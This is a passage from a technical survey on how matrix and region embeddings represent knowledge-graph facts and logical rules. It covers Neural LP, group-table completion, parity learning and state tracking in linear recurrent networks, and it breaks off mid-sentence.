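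In real knowledge graphs, some subjects have very many objects. In a standard subset of Freebase with 14,541 objects, one combination of subject and relation has 4,364 objects, so the construction needs 8,729 dimensions. Badreddine and colleagues reduce this to 1,185 by numbering the objects so that those with the same subjects are close together. For a biomedical graph with 180,992 objects, the same method reduces the number of dimensions from 36,841 to 8,471. Fewer dimensions may also be enough. Models used in practice have about 100 to 10,000 dimensions.

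The polynomial construction is fragile, however. With a million people, t⁴ reaches 10²⁴, so a small rounding error could change an answer. Badreddine and colleagues expect such solutions to be hard to find through training. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) discusses the same kind of bound for document search, where it depends on the number of relevant documents per query and not on the total number of documents. But the bound allows a relevant document to outscore an irrelevant one by an arbitrarily small amount, so it understates how many dimensions a system with a safety margin needs.

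A stricter requirement is to keep the objects' vectors fixed while allowing any set of objects to be the children of some future parent. Badreddine and colleagues prove that this takes N dimensions. With fewer, some weighted sum of the objects' vectors is zero, with weights that are not all zero, so the same weighted sum of their scores is zero for every parent. No parent can then score positive for exactly the objects with positive weights and negative for the rest, because that would make the weighted sum positive.

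### Obeying a rule for every vector

A model can store facts that fit a rule without guaranteeing that the rule holds for new entities. Suppose RESCAL stores who is whose mother, father and parent in a particular family. The rules "every mother is a parent" and "every father is a parent" then hold for everyone in the family, but only because the stored facts fit them. The rules may fail for a person whose vector is added later.

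Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, therefore require a rule to hold for all possible vectors. In a bilinear model, the rule S(x, y) ← R(x, y) holds in this sense if, for all vectors a and b,

aᵀM_R b ≥ λ_R implies aᵀM_S b ≥ λ_S

Their Proposition 1 states that M_R must then equal αM_S for some number α ≥ 0. The proposition needs one proviso, that S does not hold for every pair of vectors, since any relation at all implies an S that is always true. A proof can go as follows:

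1. Fix the subject's vector a. Each score is now the dot product of b with a list of weights, which is aᵀM_R for R and aᵀM_S for S.
2. If the two lists point in different directions, some b has a positive dot product with the first and a negative one with the second. Multiplying b by a large enough number pushes R's score above its cut-off and S's score below its own, which breaks the rule. So R's list must be a non-negative multiple of S's.
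3. The multiple must be the same for every subject. If it were 2 for a and 3 for a′, R's list for the vector a + a′ would be 2aᵀM_S + 3a′ᵀM_S. This is not a multiple of S's list, aᵀM_S + a′ᵀM_S, unless the two parts point along the same line.

The cases where a list contains only zeros, or where all the lists lie along one line, need a little more work but give the same result.

If two relations R₁ and R₂ both imply S, then R₁ implies R₂ or R₂ implies R₁. Their matrices are α₁M_S and α₂M_S, so both relations depend only on S's score. If α₁ and α₂ are positive, R₁ holds when this score reaches λ₁/α₁, and R₂ holds when it reaches λ₂/α₂. The relation with the higher cut-off implies the other. If α₁ or α₂ is 0, the corresponding relation never holds, so it implies every relation.

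In the family example, this means that if being a mother and being a father each imply being a parent, then either every mother of a child is also the child's father, or every father is also the mother. The only exceptions are when everyone is a parent of everyone, or when one of the two relations is empty. With more relations, Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert sort all those that imply S into two chains, in which each relation implies the next. These form a single chain, because all the relations are cut-offs on the same score. This rules out any hierarchy that branches, as nearly all hierarchies do.

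The result also covers DistMult and ComplEx, because they are bilinear models with restricted matrices. Rules with two premises are no easier to express. Suppose "is similar to" has the identity matrix and holds when the score is at least ½. The relation is not transitive, even though the identity matrix times itself is the identity matrix. For three vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, the first and second score ½, as do the second and third, but the first and third score −½. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that in SimplE, a variant of DistMult with separate vectors for subjects and objects, a chain rule can hold for all vectors only if its premises are never true together or its conclusion is always true.

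### Whether every vector should count

A bilinear model can still store a branching hierarchy correctly under the theorem. With N dimensions, RESCAL can store any facts about mothers, fathers and parents among N people, and both rules then hold for all of them. But the model has only stored facts that happen to fit the rules, so the rules may fail for people added later. By the theorem, unless one of the exceptions applies, some vectors make the model classify someone as a mother but not as a parent, or as a father but not as a parent. Whether a new person gets one of these vectors depends on the training.

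The proof also uses vectors of any size and sign, and many models restrict them. Suppose all entries of the objects' vectors and of M_mother and M_father are 0 or more. We can then set

M_parent = M_mother + M_father

and use the same cut-off for all three relations. The score for "parent" is never lower than either of the others, so both rules hold for all permitted vectors, and mothers do not have to be fathers. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert describe an earlier model that uses this idea, with one vector for each pair of objects, but they note that it does not extend easily to other kinds of rules.

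The proof also fails if the vectors' length is limited, because step 2 may need a very long b. Suppose all objects have vectors of length 1, and let "x lives with y" mean x₁y₁ ≥ 0.9, "x works with y" mean x₂y₂ ≥ 0.9, and "x knows y" mean x·y ≥ 0.8. If x₁y₁ is at least 0.9, the remaining entries can lower the dot product by at most 0.1, so people who live together know each other. The same is true of people who work together, yet neither "lives with" nor "works with" implies the other. The example is crude, because nobody in it can both live with someone and work with someone, but it shows that the theorem needs vectors of unlimited length. Yang and colleagues rescale their objects' vectors to length 1 after every training step, so the theorem does not strictly apply to their vectors.

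### Relations as regions

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert propose representing a relation by a region instead of a matrix. Concatenating the vectors of a and b gives a point with 2d coordinates, and R(a, b) is true if this point lies in R's region. R implies S for all vectors exactly when R's region lies inside S's. This makes a branching hierarchy easy to represent, because the regions for "mother" and "father" can be two separate areas inside the region for "parent". A bilinear model also defines a region for each relation, but the theorem shows that the shapes of these regions don't allow this.

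The 2018 paper concentrates on convex regions, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points, because a region of unrestricted shape could be an arbitrary list of points. It proves that convex regions can exactly represent any finite set of facts that obeys a set of quasi-chained rules, with the rules holding for all vectors. A rule is quasi-chained if each premise shares at most one variable with the premises before it. The second ancestor rule qualifies, because Ancestor(x, y) and Parent(y, z) share only y. A quasi-chained rule may also conclude that an unnamed object exists, which basic Datalog does not allow.

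The proof gives each object a one-hot vector and each relation the smallest convex region that contains all its facts. Every point in a region is then a weighted mixture of facts. Suppose (x, y) is a mixture of Ancestor facts and (y, z) is a mixture of Parent facts. Because the vectors are one-hot, Bob's entry in y equals both the total weight of the Ancestor facts that end in Bob and the total weight of the Parent facts that start with Bob. We can therefore pair these facts in proportion to their weights, and do the same for every other person. Each pair implies a true Ancestor fact, so (x, z) is a mixture of Ancestor facts and lies in the Ancestor region.

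This matching can fail if two premises share two variables. For example, the rule that no pair is in both "is the same as" and "is different from" has two premises that share x and y. If m is the point halfway between two objects a and b, the pair (m, m) is halfway between (a, a) and (b, b), so it lies in any convex region for "same". It is also halfway between (a, b) and (b, a), so it lies in any convex region for "different". Convex regions therefore cannot represent these four facts and also obey the rule for all vectors.

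Convex regions can also require many dimensions. Suppose there are three clubs and three people, each person belongs to a different two of the clubs, and nobody may belong to all three. In one dimension, each club is an interval on a line, and every two intervals overlap. Three such intervals always share a point, and anyone placed there would belong to all three clubs. Two dimensions are enough to avoid this. In general, if every n − 1 of n clubs share a member but nobody may belong to all n, the clubs need n − 1 dimensions.

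### Boxes, octagons and reshuffled coordinates

Arbitrary convex regions in many dimensions take too many numbers to describe, so practical models use simpler shapes. A model captures a set of rules exactly if it satisfies all of them for all vectors, and any other rule of the same kinds that it satisfies follows from them. *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings* (Charpenay and Schockaert, 2024) shows that BoxE (2020), which uses boxes, cannot capture chain rules such as the one for aunts, except in trivial cases. ExpressivE (2023), which uses parallelograms, can capture a single chain rule, but it is unclear which sets of chain rules it can capture.

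Their own model uses an octagon for each coordinate. If x and y are the subject's and object's values in that coordinate, the octagon sets upper and lower limits on x, y, y − x and x + y. Without the limits on x + y, any region that contains (a, b) and (b, a) also contains (a, a), so two people married to each other would each count as married to themselves. With them, octagons can store any set of facts, given enough dimensions. They can also exactly capture any set of rules in which one relation implies another, including branching hierarchies.

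Some combinations remain impossible. Charpenay and Schockaert prove that no octagon model exactly captures this pair of rules:

Grandparent(x, z) ← Parent(x, y), Parent(y, z)

GreatGreatGrandparent(x, z) ← Grandparent(x, y), Grandparent(y, z)

Any octagon model that obeys both rules also obeys some chain rule that does not follow from them. The difficulty arises when a rule uses the same relation twice. If no rule in a set, and no nontrivial rule that follows from the set, repeats a relation, octagons can capture the set exactly. This guarantee does not cover the second ancestor rule, which has Ancestor on both sides. Some sets of rules that combine hierarchies with mutually exclusive relations provably cannot be captured, contrary to an earlier claim about BoxE.

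Good predictions of missing facts do not show that a model can express rules. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Representing Relations as Annular Sectors* (2025) reports that its region-based model beat every model it was compared with on two measures for a large benchmark, and that BoxE also did well there, although it cannot express chain rules.

*Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks* (Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert, 2024) attributes the limits of earlier models to treating each coordinate separately. In the paper's model, a relation compares different coordinates of the two objects. For example, "y is x's mother" might require x₁ ≤ y₂, and "z is y's brother" might require y₂ ≤ z₃. Together these imply x₁ ≤ z₃, which can be the condition for "z is x's uncle". In the opposite order, the conditions are x₂ ≤ y₃ and y₁ ≤ z₂, which share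 no coordinate, so they do not imply that a brother's mother is an uncle.

This model again represents each relation by a matrix A of 0s and 1s, with at most one 1 per row. All vectors are non-negative, and R(a, b) is true if every entry of Aa is at most the matching entry of b. If A₁a ≤ b and A₂b ≤ c, then A₂A₁a ≤ A₂b ≤ c, so a chain rule holds for all permitted vectors if its conclusion has the matrix A₂A₁. The same step failed for the identity matrix in the bilinear model because similarity scores, unlike inequalities, are not transitive.

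To store the facts, the model first gives each object a random vector. For each fact R(a, b), it multiplies a by A, the matrix for R, and replaces each entry of b with the matching entry of Aa if that is larger. It repeats this until nothing changes, so every entry of b is at least as large as the matching entry of Aa. A false fact can satisfy these inequalities by chance, but longer vectors make this arbitrarily unlikely.

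Pavlović and colleagues prove that the model can capture any set of two-premise chain rules in which the second premise's relation is never the conclusion of a rule. This includes the second ancestor rule. But their method for building the matrices fails for some other sets of rules, because it handles only patterns of relations that a machine with fixed, finite memory could recognise. It fails for the same-generation rule, which Sato solved with matrix equations, because that rule requires going up some number of generations and then down the same number, and a machine with fixed memory cannot count arbitrarily high.

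If the number of inference steps has a fixed limit, the method works for every set of chain rules. It works for the two grandparent rules that octagons can't handle, since they need at most three steps. The same-generation rule covers siblings, first cousins and second cousins if the limit is high enough, but any fixed limit excludes some more distant cousins.

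## Finding the matrices by gradient descent

In most of the constructions so far, people chose the matrices or built them directly from known facts. Whether training can find them depends on how much it has to learn. This may be a vector for every object and a matrix for every relation, or only which known matrices to multiply.

### Learning vectors and matrices together

*Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) describes linear relational embedding, a method that trains both the vectors and the matrices from a list of facts. Multiplying a relation's matrix R by the subject's vector a should give a point close to the object's vector b. The answer to a question such as "who is Colin's aunt?" is the person whose vector is closest to that point.

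Minimising the distance between Ra and b is not enough, because the distance is zero if every vector is zero. Training therefore maximises the logarithm of the probability

exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ_v exp(−‖Ra − v‖²)

where the sum runs over the vectors of all objects. If all vectors were the same, each object would get the same small probability, so training has to keep them apart.

A simple test used the numbers 0 to 9 and the nine operations from −4 to +4, with 9 + 1 wrapping round to 0. The model represented each number as a vector with two entries. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, it answered all 90 correctly. It had placed the numbers around a circle, and its matrices rotated the plane, by −108.02° for +1 and by 35.98° for +3. Three rotations of −108° make −324°, which is equivalent to 36°. Applying +1 three times therefore has almost the same effect as applying +3 once, although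 the training objective did not directly require this.

The main test was a task Hinton devised in 1986. It has two families with the same structure, one English and one Italian, of twelve people each. Twelve relations, such as father, niece and aunt, give 112 facts about them. With three entries per person, the model learned all 112 facts, and it answered all of them correctly even when 12 were left out of training. In one case, the omitted facts included that Jennifer and Margaret are Colin's aunts. Hinton's 1986 network typically made one or two errors with only four facts held out.

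Here the matrix only has to map a parent's vector to a point near both children's vectors. This addresses the earlier objection to chaining relations, that one matrix cannot turn a parent's vector into two different children's vectors. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000), a longer report, gives an example from a model trained on all the facts. When the model looks for Colin's aunts, the point it reaches is 1.61 from Jennifer and 1.65 from Margaret, and the next closest person is 3.06 away.

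### An error about brothers

A real family tree with 49 people and 644 facts was harder. One model with six entries per person trained on all the facts and completed 635 of them. When training left out some facts, most of the errors on this tree had the same form. The model treated "brother of" as "son of the parents of", so a man could be his own brother. The correct rule is

Brother(y, x) ← Son(y, z), Parent(z, x), y ≠ x

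and the model had learned everything except the last condition. Paccanaro and Hinton attribute the error to the lack of an explicit mechanism for binding variables. In *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001) they add that nothing in the data states the restriction, since the training facts say who is someone's brother and never who is not.

A smaller experiment suggests why compact vectors lead to the error. It used only two entries per person and six relations that ignored sex. Colin and his sister Charlotte received the same vector because they have the same parents, aunts and uncles, so any matrix that maps Colin to his sibling also maps him to himself. With one-hot vectors, a matrix could map Colin to Charlotte alone, but the vectors would share nothing between people, and the model could no longer fill in missing facts.

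New people also require more training. Paccanaro and Hinton removed one man from the real tree, then trained the model further with a single fact about him. A fact identifying his wife was enough for the model to place him correctly, while one identifying a nephew left five errors. They contrast this with FOIL, a symbolic program from 1990 that learns rules. FOIL's rules apply to a new family without further training, although it tolerated fewer missing facts on the family-tree task.

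### Learning which matrices to multiply

Another approach is to fix the relation matrices and use training to choose the rules. *TensorLog* (Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis, 2017) was a step toward this. It turns hand-written rules into sequences of operations on fixed-size vectors and matrices. Gradient descent then adjusts weights attached to some of the facts but does not change the rules. In a question-answering program, for example, training can learn how strongly the word "director" indicates a question about who directed a film.

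*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, which builds on TensorLog's operations and also learns the rules. Each relation k has a fixed matrix M_k of 0s and 1s, taken from the known facts. If S and P are the matrices for Sister and Parent, SP times Dan's one-hot vector gives Dan's aunts, as in the earlier example. Neural LP has to learn to multiply S and P.

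One could give every possible chain of relations its own weight α_l and add up the results:

Σ_l α_l (M_k₁ M_k₂ ··· M_k_T)

where k₁ to k_T are the relations in chain l. But 237 relations form 56,169 chains of length two. Neural LP instead chooses a weighted mixture of relations at each step and multiplies the mixtures:

(Σ_k a₁ᵏ M_k)(Σ_k a₂ᵏ M_k) ··· (Σ_k a_Tᵏ M_k)

This needs only 474 weights for two steps. The weights change smoothly, so gradient descent can shift them towards useful relations. A small recurrent network produces the weights, along with others that let each step start from any earlier result, so rules can have different lengths.

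The saving has a cost. Suppose someone's uncles are the brothers of their parents and the husbands of their aunts, and let B, H, P and A be the matrices for Brother, Husband, Parent and Aunt. Giving each useful relation a weight of ½ produces

(½B + ½H)(½P + ½A) = ¼BP + ¼BA + ¼HP + ¼HA

The terms BP and HA are the two correct rules. But HP gets the same weight, even though a parent's husband is usually one's father. With two steps, Neural LP cannot weight both correct rules without also weighting the two mixed ones, but it can with four steps because the third step can start again from the original person.

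### How well Neural LP works and what it leaves out

Neural LP placed the correct answer among its top ten for 90% of questions on kinship data from the Alyawarra people of Central Australia. An earlier method that alternated between searching for rules and tuning their weights did so for 59%. On FB15k-237, the Freebase subset with 14,541 objects, Neural LP scored 36.2% on the same measure and DistMult scored 40.8%.

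When the training questions shared no objects with the test questions, Neural LP still reached 28.0% on FB15k-237, while TransE, which like DistMult learns a vector for each object, fell to 0.5%. Neural LP's rules did not refer to particular objects, and it could still look up known facts about the new objects in its matrices. This is good evidence that the learned rules hold for new objects, whereas linear relational embedding needed further training to handle them.

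A rule's weight measures how useful it is for ranking answers, and even a highly weighted rule may not be a valid inference. For example, one of the highest-weighted rules for predicting where someone married combines their nationality with the places their country contains. The rule is a reasonable guide to where to look, but it doesn't imply that the person married in any particular one of those places.

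Neural LP can learn only chains of two-place relations up to a set length. This excludes several kinds of rule:

- Recursive rules, such as the second ancestor rule. A chain of three parents finds great-grandparents, but no chain of fixed length covers every generation.
- Rules with "not" or "≠". The closest chain to "brother of" is again "son of a parent of", with the same error as before.
- Rules that require two relations to hold of the same pair, such as "a colleague who is also a friend". Adding the two matrices ranks such people highest, but it also gives a positive score to people who meet only one condition.

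TensorLog accepts a somewhat wider range of hand-written rules, but it also excludes recursion without a depth limit and requires the conditions in a rule to connect like a tree, without loops. Cohen and colleagues show that if loops are allowed, computing exact answer probabilities can be at least as hard as a notoriously difficult class of counting problems, even with two non-recursive rules and 13 facts.

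### The tensor logic experiments

In January 2026, Shah and Zadrozny published three tests of Domingos's tensor logic. The first, the ancestor calculation on biblical families, involved no training. The second trained a 64-entry vector for each of 489 places and a 64 × 64 matrix for each of two relations, "is the capital of" and "is located in". The 490 training facts linked capitals to countries and countries to regions, but never capitals to regions. Multiplying a capital's vector by both matrices gave the right region for all seven cities they report, including Tokyo, Lima and King Edward Point.

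Guessing among six regions is very unlikely to give seven correct answers out of seven. But a model that was right only 80% of the time would also get all seven right about one time in five, and seven is a small number compared with the 245 capital–country pairs in the training data. The task also avoids the difficulty with parents and children, because a capital belongs to one country and nearly every country belongs to one region.

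In the third test, on FB15k-237, Shah and Zadrozny compressed each relation's exact matrix A_r into EᵀA_rE, the form described earlier for a store of facts, and trained only the objects' vectors in E, not the relation matrices directly. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 for each question where the correct answer comes first, ½ where it comes second, ⅓ where it comes third, and so on. The model scored 0.3068 on ordinary missing facts. Shah and Zadrozny give about 0.29 for TransE and 0.478 for the best recent method.

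They then chose 1,000 test cases in which a leads to b by one relation, b leads to c by another, and a direct link also connects a to c. They removed the direct links from training and looked for c by multiplying a's vector by the matrices for the two relations, which scored 0.3346. Every case was guaranteed to have a path, so the higher score does not mean that two steps are easier than one.

This test supports a narrower claim than the one tested with Neural LP. The model received the right pair of relations for each case and did not have to discover that they implied the direct link. Both steps were also in the training facts, so multiplying the exact matrices A_r would have reached c every time, though possibly along with other objects. The result shows that compressed matrices keep much of this information when multiplied, but not that training found a rule.

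### Completing the table of a group

The clearest evidence that training can recover an exact rule comes from algebra. A group is a set with an operation ∘ that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, meaning that (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c). The set must contain an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where the operation is to perform one rearrangement after another.

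A group with n elements has a multiplication table with n² cells. Each cell is a fact with three places, a ∘ b = c. Associativity is a rule that holds for all elements, so it can be used to deduce missing cells. If a ∘ b = d, b ∘ c = f and d ∘ c = e, then a ∘ f = e.

Huh (2025), in *Discovering Group Structures via Unitary Representation Learning*, trains a model that gives each element a matrix for each of its three possible places in a fact. The score for a ∘ b = c is

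T_abc = (1/n) Tr(A_a B_b C_c)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is multilinear in the three matrices. A perfect score is 1 for the correct c and 0 for every other.

Addition on a clock with three hours shows how this can work. Let ρ(0) be the identity matrix, and let ρ(1) and ρ(2) be the matrices that shift three items by one and two places. Set A and B to these matrices and C_c to the inverse of ρ(c). For 1 + 1 = 2, the product ρ(1)ρ(1) is ρ(2), and multiplying it by the inverse of ρ(2) gives the identity matrix, whose trace is 3, so the score is 1. For the wrong answer 1 + 1 = 0, the product is ρ(2), which moves every item and so has only zeros on its diagonal, giving a score of 0. Every finite group has such a set of n × n matrices, called its regular representation.

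Matrix multiplication is associative, so the deduction about a ∘ f follows automatically in a model with these matrices. But training may not find them. The model has 3n³ adjustable numbers for a table of n² cells, so it can fit the visible cells and still get the hidden ones wrong, as it did in Huh's experiment without a penalty.

### Why a preference for low rank misleads

The usual remedy is to prefer simple solutions, which for matrices usually means those of low rank. A matrix has rank r if all its rows are weighted sums of r of them. A table of film ratings, for instance, may have nearly low rank because a few tastes explain most of the ratings, so the missing ones can be predicted. When a model multiplies matrices together, penalising the sum of their squared weights (an L2 penalty) pushes training towards a product of low rank.

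A group's table has no such redundancy. If we mark every cell that contains a particular element c with a 1 and every other cell with a 0, each row and column has exactly one 1. No row is then a weighted sum of the others, so the rank is n. The best approximation of rank r has a total squared error of n − r. The table is simple because the group operation is associative, which rank does not measure.

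Huh therefore penalises how strongly the scores react to small changes in the matrices. Huh (2026), in *Open Problem*, calls this a flatness prior, because it favours solutions around which the error changes slowly. For a complete table the penalty is

Σ (‖A_a B_b‖² + ‖B_b C_c‖² + ‖C_c A_a‖²)

with one term for each cell a ∘ b = c, where ‖X‖² is the sum of X's squared entries divided by n.

The case of 1 × 1 matrices shows what the penalty favours. Suppose three numbers must satisfy xyz = 1. The penalty (xy)² + (yz)² + (zx)² is 3, its minimum, if all three numbers are 1, but 5.25 for 2, 1 and ½. For larger matrices, each cell likewise contributes at least 3, and exactly 3 only if A_a B_b C_c is the identity and all three matrices are unitary, meaning that they preserve the length of every vector. Unitary matrices have full rank, so this penalty favours the opposite of the low rank that penalties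 usually favour.

Huh compared the two penalties on the six ways of rearranging three objects, with 60% of the table visible. With the L2 penalty, the highest score was always in the right place, but the scores never settled at exactly 0 and 1. On a table for modular addition, the model with the L2 penalty got only about 60% of the hidden cells right. With the flatness penalty, the model recovered both tables exactly.

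On tables with 97 to 120 elements, the model needed about 18% of the cells to complete group operations perfectly. A version that used the same matrices for an element in all three places needed about 5%, or about 720 of the 14,400 cells in the table for rearrangements of five objects. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, reached similar accuracy on most tasks, but the basic version of Huh's model usually learned about 100 times faster, and the shared-matrix version about 1,000 times faster.

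### What is proved about the penalty

Huh, Horesh and Jeong (2025) prove in *Functional Compression as Occam's Razor* that any model that exactly reproduces a table with n² cells has a penalty of at least 3n². Among tables in which no element appears twice in a row or column, only group tables reach this minimum, up to relabelling the rows, columns and entries. The matrices that reach it must be the group's regular representation, up to that relabelling and a change of coordinates. They checked the main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

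The theorem explains why the penalty prefers groups, but it applies only when every cell is visible and there is nothing left to predict. It does not guarantee that the best fit to a partial table gets the missing cells right, or that gradient descent finds the best fit. *Open Problem* asks for a proof that about n log n randomly chosen cells are enough. Using natural logarithms and ignoring any constant factor, this is about 575 cells for n = 120, not far from the 720 in the experiments. Huh's method also needs the number of elements in advance.

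The same preference works against most logical connectives. Huh and colleagues give "and" on the values 0 and 1 as an example of an operation that cannot reach the minimum. At the minimum, A_a B_b would have to be the inverse of C_c in every cell. Since "0 and 0" and "0 and 1" are both 0, A₀B₀ would equal A₀B₁. Unitary matrices have inverses, so B₀ would equal B₁, and the model would give the same result for "1 and 0" and "1 and 1". "Or" and "if" fail for the same reason.

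"Exclusive or" reaches the minimum because it is addition modulo 2. The penalty therefore favours operations that one can undo, whereas "and" discards information about its inputs. The model can represent any finite table, including the one for "and", but the theory gives no reason to expect it to complete partial tables of logical rules as well as it completes group tables.

### What ordinary networks learn from the same tables

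Ordinary networks can also complete group tables, but often only long after they have fitted the visible cells, a delay known as grokking. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts how Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a transformer had learned about modular addition. It represented numbers as rotations and combined them with trigonometric identities. For addition modulo 113, a rotation with frequency k gives the answer c a score of

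cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is 1 only if c is the correct sum. With k = 1, however, the neighbouring answers score 0.998. Using several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on another. Such a network can reliably choose the correct answer with far fewer dimensions than the regular representation needs. Low rank thus makes it impossible to reproduce the table exactly, but not to identify the right entries.

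Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this explanation to other groups. They found that networks learn irreducible representations, the smallest building blocks of a group's matrices. Which ones a network learns depends on its random starting weights. On addition modulo 113, two runs found the same kind of solution with different matrices. One used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, the other used 11, 12 and 18, and both were almost perfect on hidden cells.

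The explanation accounts for 95% to 98% of the variation in the networks' output scores on addition modulo 113, but only 59% for one network trained on rearrangements of five objects. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) proposes instead that networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects use cosets, which are sets such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to the third place.

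The two readings are hard to tell apart from the weights alone. The matrix of a rearrangement has a 1 in the third row and first column exactly when the rearrangement moves the first object to the third place. The rearrangements that do this form a coset, so membership of the coset is an entry of a representation. Weights that lie in a particular representation could therefore support either calculation, and deciding between them requires testing what the network computes from those weights.

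Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) later tested, in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, whether such networks also capture notions such as the identity element, commutativity and subgroups, and found evidence that they capture abstract properties. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a theory of why training leads to these solutions. It treats every group in which order does not matter as modular addition in several positions at once, with "exclusive or" on strings of bits as a special case.

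### Why parity gives gradient descent so little to work with

"Exclusive or" is easy to learn when a model is given a table of elements, but parity over an unknown subset of inputs is very hard to learn by gradient descent, because a nearly correct guess at the subset is no better than a wrong one. The gradient therefore contains little information about the subset, and one can calculate how little.

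Write each input and output as 1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, so that a parity function p is the product of the inputs in its subset. Let f be the model's output, let g be the slope of f with respect to one weight, and let E denote the average over all inputs. With the error ½(f − p)², the gradient for that weight is

E[fg] − E[pg]

Only the second term depends on which parity function is correct. There are 2ⁿ parity functions of n inputs, and they behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1, so the squares of the possible values of E[pg] add up to E[g²]. If E[g²] is 1, the average of these squares is 2⁻ⁿ.

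For 30 inputs, the typical size of the useful term is therefore 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. Estimating the gradient from m random examples adds noise of about 1/√m, so it takes about a billion examples to make the noise as small as the useful term. The difficulty comes from the learning method, not from a lack of information in the examples. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and a few more than 30 are usually enough to find the subset by elimination.

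Small subsets are much easier. If the subset is known to contain exactly two of 100 inputs, there are only 4,950 candidates, and the typical signal can be about 0.014. This is why the hardness result does not apply to the half-sibling example.

Intermediate supervision turns a large parity problem into a series of small ones. Suppose the parity depends on 20 of 100 inputs, so that there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible subsets. If the training data also show the parity of the first two relevant inputs, then of the first three, and so on, each new value is the "exclusive or" of two known quantities. There are 19 steps, each with at most 6,903 possible pairs. But someone has to supply the intermediate results, which usually requires knowing the subset already.

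A curriculum can help without revealing any intermediate results. Suppose the first examples are unbalanced, so that each input is −1 only 5% of the time and has an average of 0.9. For a subset of 20 inputs, the covariance between a relevant input and the output is then

0.9¹⁹ × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.026

while for an irrelevant input it is exactly 0. With 10,000 examples, the noise in this estimate is about 0.004, so the relevant inputs stand out. Training can then move on to balanced examples with the subset largely identified. On balanced examples alone, both covariances are 0. This method requires control over which examples the learner sees, and a fixed collection of facts may not allow that.

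## Chains of learned matrices in linear recurrent networks

Huh's model learns how two elements of a group combine. A linear recurrent network has to combine as many as its input contains. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a state, which serves as its memory:

H_t = A(x_t)H_{t−1} + B(x_t)

Here x_t is the symbol at step t, and the state H_t is a vector or a matrix. The functions A and B, which training adjusts, supply a matrix and an added term for each symbol. If the added terms are zero, the state after three symbols is

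H₃ = A(x₃)A(x₂)A(x₁)H₀

The network therefore processes a sequence by multiplying the matrices that its symbols select. Neural LP also multiplies matrices, but it takes them from recorded facts, whereas these networks learn theirs by gradient descent. No nonlinear operation is applied to the state between symbols, so these networks are an unusually close test of reading (b) of the claim.

The complete network still belongs to reading (c), because only the update from one state to the next is linear. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design in which recurrent layers alternate with small ReLU networks that process each position separately. A and B can also be nonlinear functions of the symbol.

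Engineers want this linearity for speed. Matrix multiplication is associative, so a computer can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. As with chains of ancestors, this takes only a few rounds even for long sequences. A nonlinear function inside the update would generally force the computer to finish each step before starting the next.

### Following swaps

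State tracking means working out the state of a system after a sequence of updates. Suppose a ball lies under one of three cups, and a one-hot vector records its place. Swapping the first two cups multiplies this vector by P, and swapping the last two multiplies it by Q:

- P has the rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
- Q has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

The order of the swaps affects where the ball ends up. The ball starts in the first place, (1, 0, 0). If P comes first, the ball moves to the second place, and Q then moves it to the third, so QP(1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1). If Q comes first, the ball stays where it is, and P then moves it to the second place, so PQ(1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0).

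Each row and column of P and Q has exactly one 1, and the same is true of all their products. The entries never exceed 1, so this kind of chain does not need the threshold that the aunt rule needed.

The general task is the word problem of a group, which is to find the product of a given sequence of group elements. S_n is the group of all rearrangements of n objects. S₂ contains only "swap" and "do nothing", so its word problem is parity, which *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates with a light switch. Much of the research focuses on S₅, because many practical tasks contain its word problem. For example, the same paper proves that following a chess game is at least as hard as the word problem of S₅ if each move gives only the starting square and the target square.

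### Why diagonal matrices are not enough

A full matrix for a state with 128 rows has 16,384 entries, and the network would have to produce and multiply one for every symbol. Practical designs restrict the matrices to reduce computation; Mamba, a linear recurrent network, uses diagonal matrices.

Diagonal matrices have the same product in any order, as in DistMult, so they cannot represent P and Q. The added term B partly makes up for this. For example, a network can carry out "set x to 4" and then "set x to 2" by multiplying the old value by 0 each time and adding the new one, which leaves 2. But the added term cannot perform a swap, because a swap moves values that the network already holds and the added term depends only on the current symbol.

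Merrill and colleagues prove that circuits of a fixed depth can reproduce the network's computation on inputs of any length if the matrices are diagonal or the same for every symbol. According to a widely held conjecture, no such circuits of reasonable size can solve the word problem of S₅. Transformers have the same limitation.

The experiments used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Neither Mamba nor transformers learned to compose long sequences of these rearrangements with a fixed number of layers. A simple nonlinear recurrent network learned the task with one layer, and so did a linear network with full, input-dependent matrices. This suggests that the obstacle for Mamba was the restricted form of its matrices rather than linearity.

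### DeltaNet and negative eigenvalues

DeltaNet is a compromise between diagonal and full matrices. From each symbol, it computes a key k of length 1, a value v and a number β, and then uses

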